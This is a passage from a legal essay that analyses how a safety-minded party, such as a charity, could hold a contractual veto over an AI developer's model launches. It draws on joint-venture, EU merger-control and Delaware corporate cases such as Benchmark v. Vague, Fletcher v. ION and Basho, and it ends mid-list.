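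Under the unredacted text, a company using its final say must follow the law and the joint plans, and it cannot make its partner do anything the partner reasonably believes is illegal. The company also generally cannot use its final say to avoid asking for the partner's consent where the agreement expressly requires it.

Safety questions have their own committees. A joint safety management team monitors the drug's benefits and risks. Its disputes go to a joint executive safety committee, which has the same number of senior members from each company. This committee directs urgent safety matters and decides anything that may significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. Its power could cover some launch decisions, but its members could also split evenly.

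Bristol Myers Squibb can end its collaboration with BioNTech if it determines in good faith that the drug poses an unacceptable, unresolved risk of harm to humans. After some other terminations, it must offer BioNTech a licence to specified patents and know-how so that BioNTech can continue with the drug, provided the two can agree on terms. BioNTech might still continue after a safety termination, but without its partner's money or a right to be offered that licence.

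The agreement also gives each company much better evidence than a venture investor normally receives. The company that deals with a regulator must show its partner most filings in advance and take account of reasonable comments. The partner can usually attend meetings with the regulator and receive copies of the regulator's letters. The companies also share safety data. These rights do not apply in full to trials that one company runs alone.

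A release clause needs to include a right to see test results, and that right could likewise extend to correspondence with government testers. Microsoft and OpenAI have had a joint safety board for AI models, and they would need to share the same sort of evidence with its members for them to judge a launch. Without it, a member would have to rely on the developer's summary.

The drug companies' motives differ from those of a safety-minded veto holder. Both companies earn money from a successful launch, and both may face lawsuits and lose customers' trust if the drug harms patients. Bristol Myers Squibb may also have a financial reason to delay a launch if doing so postpones a milestone payment. Its ability to refuse is useful evidence that companies will share control over a product, but not that they would give that control to someone who gains nothing when the product succeeds.

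### Who is bound, and whose interests count

English law gives joint-venture partners wide freedom to agree on vetoes, but a veto's legal effect depends on who promises to respect it. In *Russell v Northern Bank Development Corporation* (1992), a case from Northern Ireland, a bank and four executives owned shares in a brick company. The shareholders and the company had agreed that the company would not create more share capital without every party's written consent. The board later proposed a large increase in capital, and Russell, one of the executives, went to court to uphold the agreement.

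The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held that the company's promise was invalid. Legislation gave the company the power to increase its capital, and the company could not contract out of that power. But the court declared that the shareholders' promises to one another were binding as a personal agreement about how they would vote.

A personal agreement binds only those who sign it. If an executive sells his shares, the buyer can vote as it likes unless it has also signed. Partners therefore often require a buyer to sign before receiving the shares.

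The shareholders' promises worked in *Russell* because an increase in capital needed a shareholder vote. Similar promises would do less to stop a model launch, which managers can normally approve without asking shareholders, so a veto holder would want a promise from the developer itself. *Russell* does not rule that out, because it concerned a power that legislation gave the company over its capital, whereas launching a product is an ordinary business decision. But if the veto were in the developer's articles, a separate promise by the developer never to change them would face the same objection as the company's promise in *Russell*. The holder would also need the shareholders to promise not to vote for the change.

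The English High Court considered the motives for a refusal in *Wilkinson v West Coast Capital* (2005). Some shareholders of the company behind the Gadget Shop, a retail chain, including directors, bought the card shop chain Birthdays for themselves. Other shareholders complained that the opportunity should have gone to the company.

Under the shareholders' agreement, the company could not buy Birthdays without consent from holders of a specified percentage of its shares. The buyers of Birthdays held enough shares to refuse. The judge held that they could use this veto in their own interest, even though some of them were also directors. A general promise to promote the company's business did not oblige them to consent. Since they could have blocked the company's purchase, the complaint failed.

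The decision helps a safety-minded holder, who could refuse a launch without showing that the refusal was good for the developer. The parties could still remove that freedom by agreeing that the holder must not withhold consent unreasonably. A rival AI company that held the veto might use the same freedom to block a safe model and protect its own sales, much as the buyers in *Wilkinson* kept Birthdays for themselves. A release clause should therefore restrict who can hold the veto and state the grounds for refusal.

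### When a veto amounts to control

Vetoes can also bring a joint venture under merger law. In the European Union, companies whose turnover exceeds set thresholds must notify the European Commission before certain lasting changes in the control of a business take effect, and they normally have to wait for approval. Baker & McKenzie warn that a joint venture between competitors may raise competition-law problems even if neither partner buys the other.

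Under EU merger rules, control means the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a business. The European Commission's *Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice* (2008) explains that the power to block strategic decisions can be enough. If two partners can each block them, they have joint control because they must cooperate to set the company's policy. If only one shareholder can block them, it can have "negative" sole control even though it cannot force a decision through.

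The Commission typically treats vetoes over the budget, the business plan, major investments or the appointment of senior managers as giving a partner control. One of these vetoes may be enough if it is sufficiently important. The partner does not have to intend to use it, since having it already affects what the others can do. The Commission does not count the usual protections for a minority investor as control, such as vetoes over changes to the company's articles, increases or reductions in capital, and liquidation.

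Whether a budget or investment veto gives control depends on which decisions it covers. If the battery maker can refuse the entire annual budget, it can influence most of the company's activities. If it can refuse only investments above $1 billion, in a company that has never spent more than $400 million on a project, its veto is closer to ordinary investor protection.

The notice also covers vetoes that matter in a particular market. Where technology is central to a joint venture, a veto over which technology it uses can give joint control. Where products differ and companies innovate heavily, a veto over new product lines may be important in establishing control. The Commission considers the partner's rights together, but a veto unrelated to strategic policy, senior managers, the budget or the business plan cannot give joint control.

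AI development fits the description of an innovative market well. A right to refuse any new model would let its holder influence what the developer sells and when, so the Commission could treat it as an element of control. A right to refuse only models that fail a defined safety test would not affect most of the developer's product strategy. The notice does not discuss safety vetoes, and whether this narrower right counts as an element of control might depend on how many models were likely to fail.

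The practical burden would also depend on who holds the veto. A charity with no business and little turnover would be less likely to trigger an EU filing than a large technology company with its own AI products. If the technology company's veto gave it control and the parties met the turnover thresholds, they would have to notify the Commission before the veto took effect.

If the carmaker has a casting vote on the budget and business plan, the battery maker normally cannot block them, so the two companies do not have joint control. The Commission makes an exception where the casting vote has little practical importance, such as when the carmaker can use it only after several attempts at reconciliation or only in a very limited field. A developer could reduce the risk of a merger filing by keeping a casting vote over launches, but the other party would then have no real veto.

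## When a company acts without consent, in Benchmark v. Vague and Fletcher v. ION

An investor sometimes learns that a company plans to take an action on the protected list without asking for the investor's consent. The company may claim that the clause does not cover the action, or that another investor has validly waived it. Unless the two sides settle, the investor has to go to court. For a Delaware company, this usually means the Court of Chancery, where judges decide corporate disputes without a jury.

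### A merger that avoided the investors' vote

In *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague*, Noble (2002) ruled on a merger involving Juniper Financial one day before it was due to happen. Juniper issued credit cards and owned a bank. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, had invested $20 million in its Series A preferred stock and $5 million in its Series B. In 2001 Juniper needed more money, and the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) invested $145 million in a new Series C that ranked ahead of both earlier series. CIBC also gained a majority of the votes and the right to choose six of the eleven directors.

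That deal needed the early investors' approval, and Benchmark's representative and lawyer helped negotiate the new charter. It contained these terms:

- Series A and Series B, voting together, had to consent before Juniper could authorise, issue or promise to issue stock that ranked equal to or ahead of theirs.
- Each series had to consent separately to any act that would materially and adversely change its "rights, preferences and privileges".
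- CIBC could waive both of these votes, but not if the waiver would reduce the early investors' liquidation preference (the sum they receive before common shareholders if the company is wound up) or their "other financial or economic rights".

By early 2002 Juniper was short of money again. It expected to fall below its regulators' capital standard by 31 July, and only CIBC was willing to help. CIBC offered $50 million for a new Series D, which would also rank ahead of Series A and Series B.

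Juniper first considered amending its charter to create Series D. When it realised that the early investors could block the amendment, it chose a different route:

1. Juniper set up a subsidiary, Juniper Merger Corp.
2. The subsidiary would merge into Juniper. Juniper would survive, but the merger agreement would give it a rewritten charter that authorised Series D.
3. In the merger, each old Series A or Series B share would become a new share with weaker rights. The holders would also get a little cash, some common stock and some warrants (rights to buy more common stock). Benchmark called the stock and warrants essentially worthless, and Juniper did not dispute it.
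4. Juniper would then sell the Series D shares to CIBC.

The merger itself raised no money. It cut the early investors' total liquidation preference from about $115 million to $15 million. After the sale of Series D, their stake in Juniper would fall from about 29% to about 7%, and CIBC would have more than 90% of the votes.

The plan relied on a difference between two sections of Delaware's corporation statute. Section 242 gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that adversely changes the class's rights. A merger can also rewrite the charter, but section 251, which covers mergers, gives the class no separate vote. Since a 1989 case about the merger of Time and Warner, Delaware judges had held that a protective provision written in the language of section 242 applied only to amendments. The phrase "rights, preferences and privileges" in Juniper's charter closely followed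 that language, so Noble found that the separate series votes probably did not apply to the merger.

Benchmark had a better argument about the clause on authorising senior stock. That clause did not copy the statute, and it named the result Benchmark wanted to prevent, whatever method the company used. Noble called the argument appealing and rational but rejected it, because the next item on the list expressly mentioned mergers and the senior stock clause did not. Benchmark's representative also knew that investors sometimes negotiate for a vote on mergers.

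Benchmark did persuade Noble that the later sale of Series D fell within the clause, because Juniper would "issue" senior stock while the new Series A and Series B shares existed. But CIBC, the buyer of that stock, could waive the early investors' vote unless the sale would reduce their "economic rights". The sale would reduce those rights in the everyday sense, since CIBC would be paid first. Noble leaned towards a narrower reading, based on the Delaware rule that new senior stock does not change the junior stock's own terms. He thought the wording was ambiguous and counted that against Benchmark, because it was relying on an exception to CIBC's waiver.

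Benchmark had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the deal until a full trial. To get one, it had to show a reasonable probability of winning at trial, irreparable harm without the order, and a balance of hardships in its favour. It had already failed to show the first. Noble said the loss of a voting right would have counted as irreparable harm if Benchmark had shown it probably had the right. But he considered the actual harm minimal, because Benchmark would receive almost nothing if Juniper collapsed.

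The balance of hardships heavily favoured Juniper. Benchmark argued that CIBC would not let its $145 million investment fail and would offer better terms if the court stopped the deal. Noble did not think this speculation unreasonable, but CIBC said it would not improve its offer, and Benchmark could not propose another source of money. He refused the injunction, and the Delaware Supreme Court later upheld his decision.

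### The five words missing from Juniper's charter

Benchmark's case would have been much stronger if its clauses had included the words "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Those words decided an earlier Delaware Supreme Court case, *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (Veasey 1998).

Avatex was in poor financial condition, and its preferred stockholders claimed that their shares held all of the company's remaining value. In April 1998 Avatex created a subsidiary called Xetava and announced plans to merge into it. Xetava would then take the name Avatex. The merger would turn the preferred stock into common stock, leaving the former preferred stockholders with about 73% of the common stock and no priority over the holders of the other 27%.

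The charter required two-thirds of the First Series to consent to any "amendment, alteration or repeal" of the charter that materially and adversely affected the series' rights, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Court of Chancery held that no vote was necessary, reasoning that the harm came from the conversion into common stock, which was not a change to the charter.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Avatex would disappear in the merger and its charter would lose all legal effect, which Veasey treated as a repeal. The clause also mentioned consolidation, in which two companies combine to form a new one and both old charters lapse. That word would have had no purpose if, as Avatex argued, the clause applied only when the company survived a merger with an amended charter.

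Veasey then set out what different wordings achieve:

| Wording of the consent right | Vote on a merger |
|---|---|
| Covers an amendment, alteration or repeal of the charter | None |
| Adds "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" | Yes, if the merger changes or repeals the charter and this harms the class |
| Covers any merger | Yes |

Juniper adopted its charter after this decision, so Noble assumed that the charter's drafters knew about the decision. The model venture charter now includes a longer version of the phrase.

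The same rule explains both results. Preferred stock has the same rights as common stock except where the charter clearly provides otherwise, and courts will not presume special rights. Lawyers often call this "strict construction", a label Veasey disapproved of, though he kept the requirement of clear expression. The First Series had a clearly expressed right that applied to mergers, and Benchmark did not.

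Delaware has another rule that can help investors. If the company drafted a hopelessly ambiguous clause that could mislead a reasonable investor, the court reads it as the investor would reasonably expect. The rule didn't help Benchmark, because Benchmark, Juniper and CIBC had all apparently helped write the clauses. A safety-minded holder that negotiated its own release veto probably couldn't use the rule either.

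The main argument for strict reading is that investors and companies can tell from the wording whether a merger needs a vote. Noble was reluctant to unsettle a rule that drafters relied on. The argument against it is that a company can get the result the drafters tried to prevent by finding a procedure they forgot to cover. Venture investors can reasonably bear that risk, since their lawyers can copy wording that courts have already tested. It would be harder on the holder of a release veto, because no court has yet ruled on which words cover a model launch.

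The middle wording in Veasey's list also leaves a gap. The investors in *Avatex* accepted that they would have no vote on a merger that paid them cash for their shares. The cash might satisfy an investor, but a charity holding stock in order to block dangerous releases would lose its veto. It would need the broadest wording, which gives holders a vote on any merger.

### A conversion that ended the veto

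Five years after Benchmark's defeat, another company's drafters did include mergers in their protective provisions, but the investor still lost its veto. *Greenmont Capital Partners I, LP v. Mary's Gone Crackers, Inc* (Parsons, 2012) concerned a maker of organic and gluten-free baked goods. Greenmont, an investor in natural-products companies, first bought five million of the company's Series B shares for $1 million in 2007. By 2012 it owned 7,430,503 of the 12,449,071 Series B shares authorised by the charter, a majority that allowed it to give or refuse the series' consent alone.

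The company needed that consent for twelve kinds of action. These included any charter amendment and any action that "alters or changes" Series B's special rights, including by merger. But a separate section of the charter converted all the preferred stock into common stock if holders of 51% of the preferred, with both series voting together, chose to convert.

Series A appeared to make up most of the preferred stock and had fewer special rights to lose. On 8 February 2012 the company began asking holders to vote to convert, but only those who had indicated they would agree. It did not ask Greenmont. On 17 February the votes to convert reached 51%. Later that day the board amended the charter to remove the terms of the preferred stock.

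Greenmont sued three days later. It asked the court to declare the conversion and the amendment void, arguing that the vote had altered Series B's rights by eliminating them. Parsons disagreed because the power to convert was already one of the terms of the preferred stock, so using it did not change those terms. The amendment did not need Series B's consent either, because the veto lasted only while Series B shares were outstanding, and by then none were.

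Greenmont said it would never have bargained for a veto that the Series A holders could help to end. Parsons accepted that this made sense but found the charter's wording clear. The drafters had listed one action from elsewhere in the charter, a change in the number of authorised shares, as needing Series B's consent, and they could have listed automatic conversion too.

The same thing could happen in the startup, whose two original funds own 1,000,000 Series A shares and whose third fund owns 1,100,000 Series B shares. The third fund has about 52% of the preferred stock. If the charter let holders of 51% convert all of it, the third fund could end the original funds' veto by converting everyone's preferred stock, including its own. It might do this if, for example, the founders offered it something better. A release veto attached to preferred stock would therefore need protection against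 conversion by other investors, as well as against an IPO or a missed investment, as discussed earlier.

### The price of ION's missing consent

Fletcher International, a hedge fund, proved that ION Geophysical had breached the fund's consent right. In *Fletcher International, Ltd. v. ION Geophysical Corporation*, Strine (2013) then had to decide how much money the breach had cost the fund.

ION supplied technology and equipment to oil exploration companies. Fletcher bought $30 million of its preferred stock in 2005 and later bought another $40 million. The terms required Fletcher's consent before any wholly owned subsidiary of ION issued a security. Fletcher had no seat on ION's board.

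By late 2009 ION was close to bankruptcy. It agreed to put its land equipment business into a joint venture with BGP, a company owned by the Chinese state. BGP would contribute between $195 million and $245 million, but the deal would take months to close. The Bank of China lent $40 million to keep ION going until then. ION borrowed $30 million, and a subsidiary in Luxembourg borrowed the other $10 million by issuing a note that the lender could convert into ION shares.

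ION did not ask Fletcher to consent to the subsidiary's note. In May 2010 the court held that the note was a security, because the lender could convert it into shares, and that ION had breached Fletcher's right to consent. Fletcher had no veto over the joint venture or over ION's own borrowing.

The trial over damages turned on a hypothetical negotiation. The court had to imagine that ION had asked for consent before announcing the deal, and then work out what it would have paid for Fletcher's agreement. Fletcher said that it would have demanded three changes to its preferred stock:

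- a dividend 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points higher;
- a conversion price of $2.80 instead of $4.45, so that $1,000 of preferred stock would convert into about 357 common shares instead of 225;
- the return of an earlier right to redeem its stock, without a minimum-price condition.

Fletcher valued these changes at $78 million, nearly twice the loan amount. It argued that ION was desperate and would have agreed to anything.

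Strine rejected this account because it left out the other parties. ION's existing lenders had the right to approve changes to Fletcher's preferred stock. BGP was buying 19.99% of ION, and a lower conversion price would have given Fletcher more shares and reduced BGP's percentage. BGP had already sought protection against Fletcher converting its stock on the existing terms, and ION had refused. ION needed both BGP and the lenders, and neither would have accepted Fletcher's demands.

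Strine also found that BGP and the lenders could have helped ION restructure the loan so that it did not require Fletcher's consent. For example, ION might have borrowed the full $40 million itself. A limit in its credit agreement barred this, but the lenders had unanimously waived that limit for another deal in 2008. ION also believed it needed only $20 million, and it repaid the other $20 million the next day.

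Fletcher's position was weak because refusing consent would have hurt it badly. ION's preferred stock made up almost two-thirds of Fletcher's investments at the end of 2009. If the deal had failed and ION had gone bankrupt, Fletcher would probably have lost its whole investment in ION. It had no right to make ION buy back its shares, and it could not declare ION in default as the lenders could. Fletcher also thought the deal was good. ION's share price rose by as much as 47% after the announcement, and Fletcher bought more ION securities.

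ION argued that it would have avoided needing Fletcher's consent at all. Strine instead assumed that Fletcher would have acted with "at least bare rationality" and agreed in return for a generous fee, like those banks charge for their consent. He thought the best comparison was the fees ION had paid its existing lenders to approve the deal.

Those fees were small. The lenders received 0.75% of their outstanding loan to ION in June 2009 for relaxing its terms, and 0.25% in October for approving the Bank of China's loan. On $40 million, those fees would be $300,000 and $100,000. Even the larger is less than 0.5% of the $78 million that Fletcher claimed.

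The method is reasonable for a right like Fletcher's, which an investor might well sell. It also prevents a holder with a veto over one small part of a deal from claiming a share of the whole deal. But it works badly for a holder that would have refused at any price. A court could invent a fee that a safety-minded holder would never have accepted, or find that the holder had lost no money. Either way, a developer that expected to earn $50 million from an early launch could treat damages as a minor expense.

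### Injunctions, declarations and damages

A holder would therefore usually do better to stop a launch than to sue for money afterwards. The three remedies require different proof and have different deadlines.

| Remedy | What the holder must show | When it must act |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary injunction | A reasonable probability of winning, irreparable harm, and a balance of hardships in its favour | Early enough for a ruling before the company acts |
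| Declaration that the act is void | The clause covers the act, nobody validly consented or waived, and the breach makes the act void | Preferably before later transactions make the act hard to undo |
| Damages | A breach and the financial loss it caused | After the act, with its evidence of loss ready well before trial |

A judge normally has limited evidence when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction. At a full trial, each side might use emails and earlier drafts to show what an ambiguous clause meant. Benchmark could not get a full trial in time, because the two sides submitted its motion for decision on 11 July and the merger was set for 16 July. A holder in this position needs a clause that a judge can apply from the text alone.

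The cases also differ on irreparable harm. Noble treated the denial of a stockholder's vote as irreparable. In Fletcher's case, the judge who considered an injunction in March 2010 thought money would be enough, because a court could later calculate the price of the consent. That was easier to believe because Fletcher's right protected a financial investment. A safety-minded holder would have a stronger claim that money could not replace its right to refuse, particularly if the developer planned to publish a model's weights.

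In both cases, the company's financial distress counted heavily against the holders. Stopping the deals might have forced Juniper into liquidation and made ION default on its debts. Noble contrasted Juniper with a company in an earlier case that had enough money to wait for a trial. A well-funded AI developer would find it harder to claim that a few weeks' delay would ruin it, although it might say that a rival would take its customers. The judge must also consider foreseeable harm to the public, so the holder could present evidence of the model's dangers.

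A declaration can avoid some of these problems. If the facts are undisputed, the judge can decide from the documents without a trial, as Parsons did about seven months after Greenmont sued. The holder does not have to put a price on its consent. But it still has to win the argument over the wording, and acting quickly did not help Greenmont do that. The effect of a breach also depends on whether the act is void or only voidable.

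A plaintiff who asks for a declaration may still have to meet the test for an injunction. Fletcher asked the court to declare the subsidiary's note ineffective until Fletcher consented to it. The judge treated this as a request for a preliminary injunction, because ION would have had to repay what it had borrowed under the note. The joint venture closed the day after he denied the request. BGP, which had taken over the note from the Bank of China, converted it into ION shares, and the note ceased to exist.

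The judge also cited Fletcher's delay as one reason to refuse an injunction. ION announced the deal on 23 October 2009, but Fletcher did not sue until 25 November and did not ask for a ruling on its consent right until 23 December. In its claim for damages, Fletcher did not put a figure on its loss until shortly before trial, and the court refused to let it introduce analyses it had not disclosed earlier.

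Even a faster lawsuit could not have stopped the note, because ION issued it on the day it announced the deal. A developer could likewise publish a model's weights within minutes of announcing it. The holder of a release veto would need enough notice to study the test results, refuse consent and, if the developer ignored the refusal, get a hearing before the launch.

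## When an investor misuses its vetoes, in Basho v. Georgetown

Courts also hear the opposite complaint, that an investor used a valid consent right to harm the company. In *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC*, Laster (2018) ordered an investor and its manager to pay other shareholders more than $17 million over one financing round. The investor had blocked other offers until the company was almost out of cash, then made it accept the investor's own terms.

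Basho Technologies made database software. It spent more than it earned and had few assets to borrow against, so it needed to sell new shares regularly. Georgetown, a fund controlled by Chester Davenport, first invested about $2 million in February 2011, and Davenport joined Basho's board.

### The vetoes Georgetown obtained

In early 2012 Davenport proposed that Georgetown invest $10 million in a new Series F. Basho's chief executive, Don Rippert, and others objected that this would give Georgetown majority control. They brought in a Japanese customer as a second investor, and in June Georgetown invested $5 million, with an option to invest another $5 million. It could also choose a second director and picked Davenport's associate Robert Reisley.

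This compromise kept Georgetown from holding a majority of Basho's votes, but Georgetown held a majority of the Series F shares. Basho needed that majority's consent to issue stock that ranked equal to or ahead of Series F. New venture investors usually want at least equal rank, so Georgetown could block almost any outside financing. The consent clause also included the words about mergers that Juniper's charter had lacked.

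Davenport saw the opportunity at once and wrote to colleagues that Georgetown was now "the sole life line of the Company for money". He planned to wait until Basho needed cash, keep other investors out, demand full control in return for the second $5 million, and then sell the company quickly.

### The offers that failed and the money that ran out

Four possible investors came forward over the next 16 months. The valuations in the table are what each investor thought Basho was worth before the new money.

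| Investor and date | Offer | Georgetown's response |
|---|---|---|
| Updata, September 2012 | $10 million at a $71 million valuation | Refused consent and offered a loan instead |
| Tokyo Electron Devices, October 2012 | $3.75 million at an $81.5 million valuation | Blocked the deal until Basho had agreed to the loan |
| NewSpring, October 2013 | A joint investment with Georgetown | Said it would make its own offer, and NewSpring withdrew |
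| Southeast, November 2013 | $12.5 million, with another $10 million if needed | Alternately encouraged and obstructed the deal until it collapsed |

The loan gave Georgetown a second way to pressure Basho. Basho could borrow up to $7.5 million in monthly installments of up to $1.5 million, and Georgetown had to pay each installment within fifteen business days. Georgetown paid the first on time. Basho asked for the second on 23 May 2013 and received it on 11 July. It asked for the fourth on 9 September and did not receive all of it until 4 November. Davenport wrote that he was using the installments to make managers cooperate.

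On 4 November Georgetown proposed a Series G round and gave Basho 72 hours to answer. A board committee rejected the terms as too one-sided, but reversed its position after Davenport threatened to stop the loan. Southeast then made a better offer. Davenport told his team to "play along with them until time runs out", and later suggested holding back Georgetown's demands until Basho had no time to find anyone else.

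Southeast's own funding was uncertain. It raised money separately for each deal, and Tom Noonan, its most important backer for this one, never committed. He had serious doubts after a call with Davenport, and on 17 January 2014 Basho learned that he would not invest. Galleher, Basho's co-founder and chairman, did not think the company could pay its staff at the end of the next pay period.

That night Georgetown sent a revised Series G offer with a deadline of 19 hours and 20 minutes. It would invest $10 million, but $7.5 million of this was the existing loan converted into shares, so Basho would get only $2.5 million in new cash. In return Georgetown would gain:

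- a majority of Basho's votes;
- the right to choose four of the seven directors;
- twice its investment, or $20 million, ahead of earlier investors in most sales of the company;
- an 8% annual dividend, which would build up if Basho did not pay it.

The board accepted on 18 January, and the deal closed five days later. Davenport and Reisley then ran Basho through a small committee, which approved loans from Davenport's companies. They hoped other investors would put another $15 million into Series G, but those investors had contributed only $67,500 by mid-March. In March 2015 Georgetown blocked a $45 million round because it would have reduced Georgetown's percentage stake. Basho stopped operating in 2017, and its shares became worthless.

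### How the vetoes became control

A shareholder can normally use a veto in its own interest, but a shareholder that controls the company owes fiduciary duties. A majority of the votes is enough to establish control. Georgetown had no majority before Series G, so the plaintiffs, Galleher and other early investors, had to prove that it had actually controlled Basho's decision to accept the round. Proving that it had the ability to control the decision would not have been enough.

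Laster found that they had proved it, based on a combination of facts:

- Georgetown used its veto and its loan to leave Basho with no other source of money.
- Davenport and Reisley misled Basho and Southeast about what Georgetown wanted.
- Davenport undermined two chief executives, and both resigned. He threatened to sue the second, Greg Collins, personally.
- Georgetown made Basho hire an investment bank called Cowen, and Davenport then directed Cowen's work behind Collins' back.
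- Georgetown insisted on its own terms, set very short deadlines and threatened directors who resisted.

Laster also took into account Georgetown's large shareholding and its two board seats. In a footnote meant to reassure venture funds, he wrote that the veto alone would not have amounted to control. The veto's importance depended on Basho's finances, since a profitable company, or one that could borrow elsewhere, might manage for years without selling new shares.

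Once Georgetown counted as a controller, it and Davenport had to prove that the round was "entirely fair", meaning fair to Basho in both process and price. They called no expert on the price. They argued that nobody else had made a firm offer, but Laster answered that they had driven the other investors away. They also pointed out that Galleher had voted for the round as a director. Laster did not treat his vote as acceptance, because Galleher had objected at length and the only alternative was to let the company fail.

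To calculate the damages, Laster used two valuations that Basho had obtained for tax purposes. They put a common share at $0.43 at the end of 2012 and $0.13 when Series G closed. The plaintiffs' expert used these prices to value all of the plaintiffs' shares:

$20,268,878 before − $2,778,228 after = $17,490,650 lost

Georgetown and Davenport owed the plaintiffs that loss plus interest. They and a Georgetown employee who had joined the board also owed the remaining $2,778,228, because their conduct after Series G had helped destroy what was left. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in a two-page order, *Davenport v. Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC* (2019).

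### Holders that used a veto and nothing more

*Superior Vision Services, Inc. v. ReliaStar Life Insurance Company*, a 2006 case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, concerned a much simpler refusal. ReliaStar, an insurer, owned 44% of Superior Vision. The company could not pay a dividend unless investors holding two-thirds of the relevant shares agreed, so ReliaStar could block a dividend by itself, and it did. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Holds Dividends May Not Be Forced* (2006) recounts that the company sued, claiming that ReliaStar had a fiduciary duty to consent.

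The court held that a large shareholder does not become a controller merely by using a contractual right to restrict the company. It said the answer might differ if a holder with other sources of influence used its rights to coerce the board. ReliaStar's 44% stake gave it influence beyond a veto like Georgetown's, but it used its veto only to refuse consent.

Ten years later, the Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *Thermopylae Capital Partners, L.P. v. Simbol, Inc.* that a veto holder uses only its own property, even if its refusal forces the company to change its plans, while a controller manages property that belongs to others.

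A veto is legally riskier for an investor that also has a commercial relationship with the company. In *Williamson v. Cox Communications*, another 2006 case, the defendants could veto decisions of At Home's board and were also the company's only significant customers. The judge let the claim that they controlled At Home proceed. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Holds Veto Power May Constitute Control* describes this as the court's first ruling that a veto may amount to control, though the ruling came before any trial. A cloud company that supplied most of an AI developer's computing power and could also veto its launches would be in a similar position.

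### Delaware's 2025 definition

In 2025 Delaware adopted a statutory definition of a controlling stockholder. Fisch (2025), in *Contract Rights and Control*, argues that the definition covers only the power to elect a majority of the board and leaves out control through contracts. On that reading, Georgetown would not have met the definition when it negotiated Series G, because it could choose only two directors and had no majority of the votes. Georgetown would have met the definition as soon as the round closed. A party whose only power was a release veto would not meet it.

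The definition may therefore remove much of the risk that *Basho* created for veto holders, but a cautious holder would not rely on it completely. Fisch considers the omission a mistake and proposes a way to decide when contractual rights should count as control. Davenport also owed duties to Basho as a director, whether or not Georgetown was a controller. The plaintiffs originally accused some defendants of helping others breach their duties, but later dropped that claim. A holder that works closely with a disloyal director could face the same accusation even if it does not control the company.

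### When a refusal to launch would create liability

Suppose a charity can veto model launches at an AI developer and has no other power there. A new model fails an agreed test of whether it helps users with biological weapons, so the charity refuses consent. This refusal resembles ReliaStar's. The developer can keep selling its existing models, raise money, fix the new one and ask again. The charity would probably owe no fiduciary duties, even if its refusal cost the developer a great deal.

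Now suppose the charity has also lent the developer most of its cash and chooses two of its seven directors. The developer needs income from the launch to pay its staff. The charity refuses consent, delays the next installment of the loan and offers to approve the launch in exchange for two more board seats. Its concern about the model may be sincere, but it is using the developer's need for money to gain power. Under the *Basho* test, a court could find that the charity controlled the decision and require the charity to prove that the bargain was fair.

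The effect of a release veto depends on the developer's finances, even if the charity behaves well. A company with several products can survive a delayed launch, but a startup with one model might not. For that startup, the veto would have much the same effect as Georgetown's veto over new shares. The charity would then have more reason to explain its refusal carefully and leave the startup free to find money elsewhere.

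If a court found that the charity controlled the developer, the charity, like a safety-minded director, would have to connect the model's danger to the developer's own interests. If the charity gained nothing from refusing consent, it would have one advantage over Georgetown. Laster noted that courts ordinarily do not second-guess business decisions that affect all investors equally.

Several limits on the holder's role would reduce the risk:

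| Limit | Pressure it removes |
|---|---|
| No veto over financing, budgets or senior appointments | The holder cannot cut off the developer's money or choose its managers |
| No large loans or supply contracts | The developer does not depend on the holder for anything except consent |
| No right to choose directors | The holder has no allies on the board who owe it their seats |
| No payment, shares or board seats in exchange for consent | The holder cannot profit from a refusal |
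| A deadline and written reasons for each decision | The holder cannot let a launch fail by giving mixed signals |

Under these limits, the charity could still ask for more tests or a repair to the model, since those conditions concern the danger the veto is meant to prevent. But without a director, the charity would miss board discussions and would depend on its contractual right to see test results. Without a loan or supply contract, it would have less influence if the developer ignored its refusal, and it would probably have to go to court.

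### Whether fear of liability would make holders too timid

*Basho* alarmed some advisers to venture funds. Within six weeks of the decision, the Delaware Business Court Insider's *VC Firms Should Be Mindful of Potential Controller Status* (2018) warned funds that a minority investor could owe a controller's duties. *Controlling Shareholders* (2018), a post on DealLawyers.com, gave a similar warning the next month. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) reviewed later decisions and found no bright-line rules, so a lawyer may not be able to promise a client that a particular refusal is safe.

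A charity has more reason to worry about being sued than a venture fund, because a $20 million judgment could close it and even a successful defence would be expensive. Galleher sued in December 2015, and the appeal ended almost four years later, after twelve depositions and a trial with 866 joint exhibits. Refusing consent also generally carries more legal risk than giving it. If the charity refuses, shareholders may sue over lost profits, but if it consents and the model hurts outsiders, those people cannot sue it for breaching a duty to shareholders. A veto holder that fears a lawsuit might therefore approve a launch it ought to refuse.

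Delaware judges have reasons to protect ordinary refusals. According to A&O Shearman's *OptimisCorp v. Waite*, the Delaware Supreme Court has recognised that control rights encourage investors to provide capital. Laster cited research showing that even under the entire fairness test, only exceptional cases lead to large awards. *Control and Its Discontents* (2025) argues for going further by freeing controllers from fiduciary duties when they act as shareholders, except in transactions such as those that force out minority shareholders. Under its proposal, courts would still examine decisions where a controller had plausibly distorted the board's process, as Georgetown did.

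A holder that simply refuses and explains why seems unlikely to lose such a case. The cost of defending one is a better reason to hesitate, because a wealthy developer could threaten to sue even if it expected to lose. Collins offered to resign in November 2013 partly because Davenport had threatened to sue him, although nobody had filed a claim. A holder could ask the developer to pay for its legal defence in advance, or to fund insurance that covers refusals made in good faith.

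## Whether a contract can bind the board, in the Moelis litigation

A veto holder with good reasons for refusing consent can still lose if the company had no power to grant the veto in that form. Vetoes outside the charter carry this risk because section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute gives the board its authority except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Companies still put vetoes in stockholder agreements. A Delaware judge struck down one set of them in February 2024, and the state legislature changed the law within months. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the judge's decision in January 2026 without deciding whether he had been right about the old law.

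### The founder's eighteen vetoes

Ken Moelis founded the investment bank Moelis & Company and took it public in 2014. As part of that process, the bank signed a stockholder agreement with three entities he controlled. The board could not approve 18 kinds of action without his side's prior consent. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, a later case about a similar agreement, quoted the full list. It included:

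- debts, investments and new lines of business above $20 million;
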